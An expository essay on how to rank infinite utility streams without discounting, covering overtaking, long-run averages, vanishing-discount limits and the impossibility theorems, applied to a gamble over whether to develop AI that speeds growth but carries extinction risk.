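Some economies without discounting have a best plan. In *Treating the Future Equally*, Cai and Nitta study one in which capital cannot grow beyond a maximum. They find the best plan for each finite horizon, then lengthen the horizon. Under two conditions, these plans approach one that is optimal by the overtaking criterion.

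### Long-run averages and vanishing discount rates

A planner could compare long-run average utility instead of total utility. At γ = 2, flow utility approaches 7 with or without AI, so the average is 7 either way if humanity survives. An extinction risk of δ reduces it to 7(1−δ), so the planner refuses any risk. But the planner also sees no benefit in a perfectly safe AI, or in getting rich this century instead of in a million years, because no finite period affects the average. With log utility or γ = 0.7, both averages are infinite. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (2017) describes the average criterion as unselective, because it leaves too many options tied, and overtaking as overselective, because it may rule out every option.

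Chichilnisky and colleagues object to criteria that ignore either the present or the distant future. Discounting ignores the distant future because, if utility is bounded, once a discounted sum favours one path, no change confined to sufficiently distant generations can reverse the ranking. They suggest adding a discounted average of utility to a measure of its long-run level. If the two parts have equal weight in the reference gamble, the cutoff at γ = 2 and ρ = 3% falls from 7.4% to 3.7%. The other two planners cannot use this method because it requires bounded utility.

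Jonsson and Voorneveld instead compare the discounted sums of two paths as the discount rate shrinks towards zero, and rank the path that stays ahead in the limit as better. Under this method, the alternating path and its postponed copy are equally good if the compensation for postponement is exactly ½, and postponement is better if the compensation is larger. More generally, society can postpone a path by one generation without loss if it receives the path's average utility as compensation.

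The limit ranks every pair of paths that overtaking or catching-up can rank. It never reverses their ranking, but it sometimes ranks two paths equally when those criteria rank one higher. For the reference gamble, it gives the same cutoffs as overtaking without discounting: 93.3% with log utility and zero at γ = 2. The discounted cutoffs in the table above approach these values. Jonsson and Voorneveld define the limit only for bounded utility, but the calculation also works for log utility under steady growth. At γ = 0.7 it fails because both sums are infinite once ρ falls to 0.6%.

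### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A planner might hope for a formula that treats all generations equally and gives every possible future a score. Several theorems show that no such formula exists. They concern two requirements:

- Strong Pareto: if at least one generation is better off and none is worse off, the future as a whole is better.
- Anonymity: swapping the utilities of any two generations makes a future neither better nor worse.

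Discounting violates anonymity, because moving a good year to an earlier date raises the sum. Jonsson and Voorneveld summarise two results about planners who insist on both requirements. Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no continuous numerical score satisfies both for all infinite utility streams. A continuous score is one that cannot jump when utilities change very slightly. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no numerical score satisfies both requirements, even a discontinuous one. Cai and Nitta quote Koopmans's 1960 explanation of why neutrality about timing causes trouble: "there is not enough room in the set of real numbers" to label all the levels of satisfaction.

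However, a planner can rank futures without scoring them. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete and consistent ranking satisfying both requirements exists. But William Zame (2007) and Luc Lauwers (2010) showed that nobody can prove this without the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain mathematical objects exist without saying how to construct them. Any ranking that satisfies both requirements and that someone can write down must therefore leave some pairs of futures unranked.

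These theorems rule out a universal scoring formula and an explicit complete ranking. They leave room for overtaking, which satisfies both requirements but is incomplete, and they do not show that any particular pair of futures cannot be compared. The criterion that takes the limit as discount rates approach zero is also incomplete. Jonsson and Voorneveld construct a path whose running total switches between 0 and 1 over increasingly long periods, and their criterion cannot compare it with a single payoff of between ¾ and 1.

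Cai and Nitta use the hyperreal numbers, a larger number system in which infinite totals can differ in size. This seems to remove the gaps, but arbitrarily. Comparing two infinite totals requires a rule for which infinite sets of dates are decisive, and the rule must select either the odd years or the even years. That choice alone determines which of the two alternating paths is better. The known proofs that such a rule exists also rely on a form of the axiom of choice.

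Chichilnisky and colleagues think that incompleteness is a serious fault. Someone who cannot rank some of the outcomes in a series of decisions may behave unpredictably, even when there is no uncertainty. One reply is that paths that cannot be ranked rarely arise in practice. *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, a forum post, reports a proof by Adam Jonsson that taking the limit as the discount rate approaches zero can compare any two paths that result from choosing among finitely many options at each step. In the reference gamble, growth is steady, so one option eventually moves ahead permanently, and the overtaking criterion identifies a better option at every level of risk.

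Chichilnisky and colleagues prefer to avoid infinite totals by discounting only for the chance of extinction, as the Stern Review did, so that all generations that do exist count equally. Expected total utility is then finite if each person's utility is bounded and the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. With a permanent extinction hazard of 0.1% a year in both futures and no other discounting, the cutoff in the reference gamble is 0.6% at γ = 2. Log utility is unbounded, but its expected sum is also finite here, and its cutoff is 91.5%. At γ = 0.7, the hazard is too low to make the expected sum finite in either future, so the planner again needs an overtaking criterion.

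### Whether the order of years should matter

The overtaking criterion ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 1, …) because the first path's running total is never behind and is ahead after every odd year. Yet swapping each odd year with the even year after it turns one path into the other. Anonymity does not require the planner to rank the two equally, since it covers only finitely many swaps and this conversion needs infinitely many. Some economists want a stronger principle that would require equal ranking.

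Jonsson and Voorneveld answer that this would conflict with other reasonable requirements. Suppose the two paths are equally good. Putting the same bad year in front of both should not change that, so (0, 1, 0, 1, …) and (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) are also equally good. Then (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) is no better than (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …), even though the first generation is better off in the former and nobody is worse off. Accepting the stronger principle therefore means giving up either strong Pareto or the idea that adding the same first year to both paths makes no difference.

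This reply defends the order of years within a path, but the AI comparison also depends on matching the two futures by date. Both societies in the reference gamble pass through every level of consumption above today's, and the one without AI spends 15 times as long at each. Suppose a planner with log utility and no discounting adds up well-being until each society is a thousand times richer than today. The AI society gets there after 23 years with a total of 218, and the society without AI gets there after 345 years with a total of 3,265. The ratio is 15 to 1 wherever the planner stops, so this comparison favors the society without AI even if AI carries no risk of extinction.

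Matching by date is easier to defend because it compares the two societies over the same number of years. Matching by consumption penalises a society for getting rich quickly, because it leaves out the rich years that society has while the other is still catching up. But both methods eventually include every year of both futures, and the 93% cutoff holds only for a planner who matches by date.
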